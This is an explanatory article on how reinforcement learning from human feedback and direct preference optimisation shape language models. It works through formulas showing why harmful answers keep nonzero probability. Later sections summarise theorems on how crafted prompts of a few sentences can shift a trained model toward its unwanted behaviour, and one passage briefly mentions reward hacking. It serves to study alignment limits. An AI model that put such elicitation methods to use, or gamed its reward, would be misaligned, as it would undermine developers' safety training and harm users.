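# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the limits of its control over language models

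## How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on judgements about which of several answers is better. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an optimisation procedure then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted RLHF because most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write or define one. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its refusal of some requests, comes from this training.

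RLHF changes how likely the model is to give each possible answer. It does not install rules, so any claim about how much control it gives is a claim about probabilities.

### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes language models as estimates of a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The most popular kind builds this distribution one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far. Its first and longest training, on huge quantities of text, adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Korbak objects that this objective rewards imitating all of the internet text in the training data, including a good deal that people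 would rather a model did not imitate.

The last stage of the model's computation produces a score for each token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a user has asked for something that the developer wants the model to refuse, and the vocabulary has just three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The powers of e are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so "Sorry" has a probability of 84.4%.

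The temperature setting divides every score by the same number before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, which makes the probabilities more even, while a temperature below 1 spreads the scores apart and has the opposite effect.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
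| Sure | 1 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Well | 0 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

A decoding method then picks one token. Sampling draws it at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the model would open with "Sure" about 114 times in a thousand runs of the same prompt. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would open with "Sorry" every time. Which method works better depends on the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the temperature to 0, which makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding, for their final tests because it gave better results than higher temperatures. Greedy decoding is not a safeguard in itself, because the model would open with "Sure" every time if that token had the highest score.

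Any power of e is above zero, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that individual tokens usually have nonzero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a 200-token answer in which each token has a 99% probability comes up word for word only about 13% of the time.

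### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of preference training that became the template. OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement.

The contractors began by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Many researchers reserve the term "base model" for the model before this stage. Here it means the model after this stage, written π_base, because the mathematics of RLHF refers to the model at the point where preference training starts. The model that preference training produces is called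 the preference-trained model, written π.

OpenAI then collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, showing a contractor between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking produced many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The data are noisy, since any two of these contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

OpenAI then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. OpenAI built its reward model from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, the one that produces token scores, and training the rest to output one number instead. What ties that number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

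P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(r) means e to the power r. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 3.5 and answer B at 1.5. The gap is 2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of zero means 50% and a gap of 4 means 98%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same formula for an assistant they built at the AI company Anthropic.

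For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. When the model scores A 2 points higher than B, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao proves this briefly by showing that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A high score therefore means that an answer beats the alternatives, but it may still be unacceptable, because one answer wins the comparison even when both are harmful.

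The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to make answers more likely if they score better than expected and less likely if they score worse. People don't rate any answers during this step. For InstructGPT, it used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels.

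Without a brake, the procedure would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

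where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the base model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model trained. Scores for unfamiliar answers are less trustworthy.

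In practice, how tightly the penalty constrains the model varies a lot. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, about enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also guarded against a failing reward model by repeating the cycle. Roughly every week, they collected fresh comparisons of answers from their newest models and trained new reward models on the enlarged data. Their reward models had been least reliable at high scores, where the older data included few examples.

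### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, which gives each answer's new probability in terms of its old probability and its reward. Rearranging this solution gives the reward for which a given trained model would be optimal. That reward is β × log(π/π_base), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Human choices can therefore be predicted from the probabilities that the trained and base models give to each answer, and training adjusts π until the predictions fit. For example, with β at 1, if the trained model has doubled the base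 model's probability for answer A and halved it for answer B, the predicted odds that people prefer A are four to one, a probability of 80%.

Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarizing, short dialogues and controlling sentiment. In theory both methods have the same optimum, so arguments about that optimum apply to both. PPO trains on new answers that are scored as the model changes, whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs.

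### From Atari games to written rubrics

Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. This feedback covered less than 1% of what the programs did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula for the reward. The team compared its reward scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. It also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human raters make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

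Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries, but their labellers liked output that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues later collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In response to the earlier problem, they trained their labellers closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to almost anything that customers typed, and the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. In the same year, Bai and colleagues published their work on Anthropic's assistant, which used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

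Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. The first substitute was AI feedback. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a language model labels the comparisons, and humans only write the rubric it follows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) lists ordinary annotators, experts, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) divides the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's initial training into RLHF, verifiable rewards, and rubrics as rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. With rubrics, an AI judge marks the answer against a list of written criteria, and the marks are combined into one number. Rubrics extend the training to open-ended tasks with no single correct answer, but the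 result depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Work on rubrics has grown enough to have its own overview, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), whose references include work on rule-based rewards for safety and on reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure.

In the strict sense, "RLHF" means training with human comparisons, a fitted reward model and PPO, which describes InstructGPT well but covers only part of current training. "Preference training" is the safer term for all training on judgements of which answer is better, including DPO and AI feedback. It excludes training on verifiable rewards, which matters less for harmful text because a program can check a sum, but a person or a model still has to judge whether a reply to a distressed user is harmful.

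The mathematics of the objective stays the same when the source of the reward changes, because it requires only a number for each answer. Experimental results are less likely to carry over. A bias in a reward model trained on contractors' judgments in 2022 may or may not appear in an AI judge using a rubric in 2026, so researchers have to test for it separately.

### What full control would mean, and how it fails

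People who ask whether preference training gives developers full control over a model may be applying any of three standards. Each can be expressed in terms of query risk, the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful according to a stated test.

*Zero probability* is the strictest standard for a single prompt. It requires the model to give every harmful answer a probability of zero. Query risk is then zero, and no number of attempts will produce a harmful answer. Softmax is an obstacle to meeting this standard because it gives every token a probability above zero.

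*A guaranteed upper limit* allows harmful answers but caps their rate over a stated mix of prompts, for example at one in a million answers. A low rate in a test is only an estimate for prompts like those tested, so a guarantee needs an argument that also covers untested prompts.

*Safety on every possible prompt* requires the model to be safe on each prompt, not just on average. The query risk must stay within the level the developer has accepted, whether zero or tiny, for every prompt that anyone could enter, including nonsensical prompts and those in rare languages. Because people can deliberately construct prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model meets this standard.

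Two chatbots can both give one harmful answer in 10,000 on average but differ in which prompts cause them. In the first, every prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. In the second, one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. Both chatbots satisfy the same upper limit on the average rate, but a user who finds one of the second chatbot's failing prompts can repeat the failure at will.

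Those two chatbots also fail for different reasons. The first fails because of sampling. The model gives nearly all the probability to a safe answer, but sampling occasionally picks something else, such as "Sure", which has a probability of 11.4% in the table. Greedy decoding removes this failure if the most probable tokens lead to a safe answer.

The second chatbot's most likely answer is itself harmful, so greedy decoding would only make it fail more consistently. One possible cause is an input that the training did not cover. For example, more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse a request in English but still comply with it in a language that rarely appeared in preference training. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages despite having seen so few of them,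 and refusals may also carry over.

The other possible cause is a reward that favours the wrong thing, even though the training covered the prompt and did what it was set up to do. InstructGPT is a mild, openly reported example. While collecting training data, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A model that complies with a harmful request after such training has learned the behaviour that the comparisons favoured, and more comparisons of the same kind would make the harmful answer more likely.

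Real failures can mix these causes. For instance, a reward model may give a high score to a bad answer because its training data included nothing similar. This counts as a wrong reward, since the score then misdirects the language model's training. Running the same prompt many times usually shows whether sampling caused the failure. Distinguishing an uncovered input from a wrong reward requires checking whether the reward model ranks the harmful answer above a safe one, and for commercial chatbots, normally only the developer can do this.

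## What the training objective does to unwanted answers

The RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution. The solution is a formula for the probability that a model would assign to each answer, including harmful ones, if training fully maximized the objective.

### Solving the objective

For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

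where KL(π ‖ π_base) is the average of log(π(y) / π_base(y)) over answers y drawn from π. The best possible distribution, written π\*, is

π\*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(π\*(y) / π_base(y)) + β × log Z. Putting this expression in place of r(y) in the objective makes the π_base terms cancel, which leaves

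β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π\*.

The ratio between two answers makes the effect of training easier to see:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π_base(A) / π_base(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Training multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the gap in their rewards and on β. A one-point gap changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The factor is never zero, so no finite reward removes an answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the base model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the objective has exactly one optimum, which also gives every answer a nonzero probability.

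### A worked example

Suppose a base model can respond to a risky request in three ways, and the reward model scores a harmful answer at −4, a refusal at 1 and a helpful safe answer at 2.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −4 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.0008 | 0.0000023 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.30 | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.075 |
| Helpful and safe | 2 | 0.50 | 0.723 | 0.819 | 0.925 |

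At β = 1, multiplying each answer's base probability by exp(r) gives 0.0037, 0.8155 and 3.6945. These products add up to Z = 4.5137, and dividing the first by Z gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.0008. In a million such requests, the base model would give the harmful answer 200,000 times on average. The optimal model would give it about 812 times at β = 1 and 2.3 times at β = 0.5.

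The refusal also becomes less likely, even though its reward is positive. An answer gains probability only if its reward is above β × log Z, which is 1.51 at β = 1, and the refusal's reward is 1. So when a reward model scores a safe, helpful reply higher than a refusal, stronger optimisation reduces refusals along with harmful answers.

### Why the optimum keeps every answer

The KL penalty stays finite if the model drops an answer, so an infinite penalty can't explain the surviving 0.0008, as people sometimes claim. KL(π ‖ π_base) averages over the answers that the trained model gives, so an answer with zero probability under π contributes nothing. A model that never gave the harmful answer and kept the other two in their original proportions would incur a penalty of only 0.22 × β. The penalty is infinite only in the opposite case, where the trained model gives an answer that the base model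 never gives.

The forward KL, KL(π_base ‖ π), averages over the base model's answers and becomes infinite when one of them disappears. The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training and found that raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model close to its base in reverse KL while the model still loses many of the base model's answers.

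The optimum keeps the harmful answer because its reward is balanced against its share of the penalty. An answer's net score is r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_base(y)), and moving a little probability from an answer with a low net score to one with a higher net score improves the objective. At β = 1 and its original probability of 0.20, the harmful answer has a net score of −4, so lowering its probability improves the objective. If its probability had already fallen to one in a million, the logarithm would add 12.2 points and the net score would be 8.2, so raising its probability would improve the objective. At the optimum, its probability is about 0.0008, and all three answers have a net score of 1.51. As an answer's probability approaches zero, its net score grows without limit, so the optimum never gives it a probability of zero.

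However, eliminating the harmful answer entirely can lower the objective only slightly. The best model that never gives the harmful answer scores 1.5063, less than a thousandth of a point below the optimum of 1.5071.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises a prior probability by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and rescaling. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, so training approximates the revised distribution. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, a text that has a 1% chance of being inoffensive keeps 1% of its base probability before rescaling. Its probability would drop to zero only if the scorer gave it a 0% chance of being inoffensive,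 which is a reward of minus infinity.

They also show that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie. In the example above, the helpful safe answer would have a probability of 1, and the harmful answer and the refusal would each have a probability of 0. Korbak and colleagues regard this collapse as a flaw of the objective even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should be able to produce varied text. In theory, the KL penalty prevents the collapse but also keeps the harmful answer possible.

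A developer can define a target that gives unwanted texts zero probability by replacing the exponential with a strict rule. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The rule multiplies the base probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise. After rescaling, texts with curses have zero probability, and the relative probabilities of all other texts are unchanged. Defining this target doesn't guarantee a model that matches it, because the model may be unable to represent that distribution. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish failure to specify the right target from failure to approximate it.

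*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the approximation failed badly. It used eight random bigram models as base models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. With a yes-or-no reward and β at 0.02, heavy optimisation raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6% on average, leaving about four invalid outputs in a thousand. But the outputs lost most of the variety that the KL penalty is meant to protect, and their distribution ended up far from the target. Another bigram model came much closer to the target distribution, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. Large language models can represent far more distributions than bigram models, so these numbers don't carry over to chatbots.

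### How close training gets to the optimum

All of this describes a model at the optimum. To measure how far real training falls short, researchers need to know how much reward the optimum would bring. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimum's average reward exceeds the base model's by exactly

β × ( KL(π\* ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π\*) )

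The proof averages the expression for r(y) derived above over the optimum's answers, then over the base model's, and subtracts the second average from the first. The β × log Z terms cancel. In the worked example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.307 and 1.007. Their sum, 1.314, equals the rise in average reward from 0.500 to 1.814.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple also show how to estimate this limit from the base model's answers alone, and they compare it with three methods. The first two, PPO and GRPO, train the model. GRPO is related to PPO and scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. The third, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers from it and returns the one with the highest reward.

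The safety test used a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to elicit harmful text. The other test used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gain in average reward within the range of KL divergences studied.

| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
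| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

On the safety task, the best runs of both training algorithms achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. PPO runs ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings. The models were small, and the gains are in reward-model points, which don't directly measure how many harmful answers remained. Because even the best runs fell short of the possible gain, we can't use the formula for π\* to calculate the harmful-answer rate of a model trained with PPO or GRPO.

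Best-of-N comes close to the limit but doesn't remove the harmful answer either. In the worked example, it returns the harmful answer only if all N draws are harmful, which has a probability of 0.2 to the power N. With ten draws, this happens about once in ten million requests, but the model has to generate ten answers to every request. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used values of N up to 10,000.

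Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a possible explanation for the gap. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, and construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward at every step, but at first inferior answers gain so much probability that the best answer becomes extremely rare. The training signal favouring it then almost vanishes, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to improve much, and it strongly counteracts the decline only after the best answer's probability has become exponentially small. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it always samples from the unchanged base model.

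The theorem concerns the best answers, so it doesn't predict how common harmful ones will be. It does show that training can stall far from the optimum even when the reward is right and the calculations are exact.

Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the reference, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest version of the model. Every round that reached its optimum would then multiply each answer's probability by exp(r/β) again. Two such rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.5, and the harmful answers in the example would fall from 812 to 2.3 per million, though no finite number of rounds would bring them to zero.

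### When training fixes only the gap

In DPO and similar methods, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. This gap can widen even when the rejected answer becomes more likely. Suppose that training on the helpful and harmful answers from the example ends with probabilities of 70% for the helpful answer, 25% for the harmful one and 5% for the refusal. The loss has fallen because the helpful answer is now 2.8 times as likely as the harmful one, up from 2.5 times, even though the probability of the harmful answer has risen from 20% to 25%.

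Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the mechanism gradient entanglement. An answer's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely as quickly as possible. A DPO step moves along the gradient of the preferred answer, g_w, and against the gradient of the rejected answer, g_l. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

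preferred answer: C × ( |g_w|² − g_w·g_l )

rejected answer: C × ( g_w·g_l − |g_l|² )

where C is a positive number and the product g_w·g_l is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If |g_w|² is 4, |g_l|² is 1 and the product is 1.5, the changes are 2.5 × C and 0.5 × C, so both answers become more likely. If the two lengths are swapped, the changes are −0.5 × C and −2.5 × C, and both become less likely. The gap widens by 2 × C either way. When both answers lose probability, other answers gain it, and the comparison contains no information about whether those are any better.

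Both patterns appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B. The cause seems to be the words the two answers share. In a test with GPT-2, a small model, the answers were sentiment labels. When each label was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the right label became more likely and the wrong one less likely. When both labels continued with the same words after that first word, the right label also became less likely, and its probability fell further as the shared ending grew longer.

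Some methods add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. In these experiments, such methods consistently raised that probability. But by the same algebra, the extra term makes it harder to lower the probability of the rejected answer, which is the priority when that answer is dangerous. The experiments used summaries and sentiment labels, so they don't show how often this effect makes harmful text more likely. The effect is consistent with DPO and RLHF sharing an optimum, because that optimum assumes enough comparisons to determine the probability of every answer, and a finite set of pairs leaves many undetermined.

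### Objections to the argument

Part of the argument is redundant for a softmax model, which gives every answer a nonzero probability and so fails the zero-probability standard whatever its training objective was. But softmax alone does not determine whether a harmful answer has a probability of one in ten or one in a googol. The formula for π\* provides an estimate of that probability, which a guaranteed upper limit requires.

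Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but decoding can. Greedy decoding gives zero to every token except the most probable one. Truncated sampling can keep more than one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", top-p sampling with p at 0.95 removes "Well" and raises "Sure" from 11.4% to 11.9%. With p at 0.8, only "Sorry" remains.

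This objection refutes the claim that a deployed system can never give an answer zero probability. For a particular prompt, truncation can even reduce query risk to zero if every harmful answer needs at least one of the removed tokens. However, the cut-off depends on a token's probability and not on whether it is harmful, so it also removes rare harmless wording and keeps harmful continuations to which the model assigns high probability. Truncation therefore does not establish safety on every possible prompt. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also change the decoding settings.

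The formula also does not describe training without a KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent methods that remove the penalty and others that weaken it over time or replace the reverse KL with the forward KL. These methods come from training on verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics and code, where a strong penalty can hurt performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a penalty of β = 0.04 delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. Where developers do keep an explicit KL penalty, it often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

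Removing the KL penalty strengthens the pressure against low-scoring answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, the theoretical optimum gives a harmful answer zero probability whenever a safe answer scores higher. A softmax model can approach this optimum but not reach it. For prompts where the reward ranks the answers correctly, the objection therefore applies to the upper limit, which could become much lower.

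Switching to a forward KL penalty has the opposite effect, because it forbids zero probabilities. The optimum has the form π(y) = β × π_base(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example at β = 1, the harmful answer keeps a probability of 3.0%, or about 30,000 cases in a million instead of 812.

The last objection is that a probability above zero may be too small to matter. This is largely right for a single prompt with a correct reward. At β = 0.1, the harmful answer in the example has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷. A service that handled a billion such requests a day would produce it, on average, once in hundreds of trillions of years. Developers often set β lower. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.05 on their safety task. At 0.05, the top of that range, a gap of two reward points divides the odds of the worse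 answer by about 2 × 10¹⁷.

When a model trained with such settings still gives harmful answers at a measurable rate, the floor set by the KL penalty is therefore unlikely to be the cause. More plausibly, training stopped short of the optimum, the prompt was unlike those in training, or the reward favoured the harmful answer. A small β makes an error in the reward worse. If the reward model mistakenly scored the harmful answer at 2.5 instead of −4, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would give that answer 98% of the time. A tiny calculated probability can support an upper limit for prompts that the training covered and the reward model scored correctly, but not a claim of safety on every possible prompt, because training adjusts one shared set of parameters using a finite sample of prompts, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the model comes close to the optimum on any others.

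## Theorems on what training and filtering can guarantee

The formula for the optimal model covers one prompt at a time and assumes that training reaches the optimum for that prompt. Developers also need to know how a model behaves on prompts that training did not cover, and whether a filter (a separate program or model that checks prompts or answers and can block them) will catch what training fails to fix. Researchers have proved theorems on both questions, most of them negative, but each rests on assumptions that real chatbots may not meet. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees as an open problem.

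### Prompts as evidence

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. In its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, every sentence has a rating from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The average rating of a model's sentences measures how well it behaves.

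The bad component has a small weight, w. We can picture the model as choosing a component at random before the text begins and letting it produce everything that follows. Any text already present is then evidence about which component is at work, and Bayes' rule gives the odds after a prompt s:

odds of the bad component = w / (1 − w) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

The evidence in the prompt is the logarithm of the last ratio. If w is one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8, so about 14 units of evidence make the two components roughly equally likely.

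| Evidence in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 0.11% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 21 | 99.92% |

Safety training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would raise the evidence needed by only 6.9 units, because the odds grow exponentially with the evidence.

The main theorem needs two more assumptions. The bad component's average rating must stay below some fixed negative number after every possible prompt. Also, however long the text already is, each further sentence drawn from the bad component must add more than k units of evidence on average. There is then a prompt of about

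( log(1/w) + log(1/t) + log 4 ) / k

sentences that brings the whole model's average rating below that negative number plus a small margin t. With w at one in a million, t at 0.1 and k at 5, the formula gives 3.5 sentences.

The proof is an averaging argument. A run of n sentences from the bad component carries more than n × k units of evidence on average, so at least one such run must carry more than n × k units. Using that run as a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by more than exp(n × k). Once n is large enough, the good component hardly affects the answer.

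Wolf and colleagues also show that several defences lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour but don't make such a prompt impossible. With best-of-N sampling, the evidence needed rises by log N, or 6.9 units for a thousand draws. If the developer places fixed instructions before the user's text, the prompt needed grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to outweigh them. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the prompt has moved the whole distribution to the bad component.

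### Are trained models mixtures of this kind?

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so describing a model as a mixture requires almost no assumptions. The doubtful premise is that the bad part stays bad and recognisable however long the text becomes.

Suppose a model produces a harmful sentence one time in a million, at random and regardless of what came before. Harmful text has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no persistent bad component. A component that produced only harmful sentences would give a run of ten of them a probability of 1, while the model gives that run a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so the component's weight could be at most 10⁻⁶⁰. Longer runs lower this limit towards zero. The RLHF optimum keeps every answer possible, but that alone doesn't make the theorem apply.

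There are reasons to expect something closer to a mixture in practice. Training text comes from many sources, and a source that is abusive in one paragraph is likely to be abusive in the next. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of text it is continuing. Wolf and colleagues found that, in Llama models, the internal representations of positive and negative statements about a behaviour formed separate clusters.

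Their main test used Llama 2 13B chat, a preference-trained model from Meta. They could not extract a true bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in. Each sentence from the copy carried about 20 units of evidence that the copy, rather than the original, had written it. After the original model received about three sentences from the copy, its behaviour converged on the copy's, which was close to the length the theory predicted. A fixed instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

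These results fit the theory but don't establish its premise. The experiments used the unmodified chat model as the good component in one measurement and as the whole mixture in the other, and the fine-tuned copy was never part of that mixture. They tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so they don't show whether a model contains a persistent component for, say, dangerous medical advice.

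The estimate of k was about five times larger in the chat version of the model than in the pretrained version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Suppose training cuts w from one in a thousand to one in a million and raises k from 1 to 5. Bad behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer on ordinary prompts, but the text needed to reach even odds shrinks from about seven sentences to three.

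### The space left for safe behaviour

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming persistent components. They divide a prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (its phrasing). The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities. They assume that harmful answers remain in the trained model's support, the set of answers with a probability above zero.

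If a concept has n possible answers, the model's behaviour is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Each list is a point in a geometric figure called a simplex. With three answers, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one answer. The harmful zone contains all the points where the query risk, which is the combined probability of the harmful answers, is at least p. At these points, a user needs at most 1/p attempts on average to get a harmful answer. Su and colleagues assume that rewording the query can move the model's point a distance ε towards the harmful zone.

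Training could have produced many different models, each with its own point. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that the model is in the harmful zone already or that rewording can move it there:

1 − D × V

V is roughly the share of the simplex's volume that lies beyond the reach of rewording. D is the highest density of trained models anywhere in that region, relative to an even spread over the whole simplex. Their product is the largest possible share of models in the region, and every other model is vulnerable. V shrinks as ε grows and as harmful answers come to outnumber safe ones. Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to outnumber safe ones because harmful answers are usually long texts with many possible wordings, while people can write only a limited number of safe replies.

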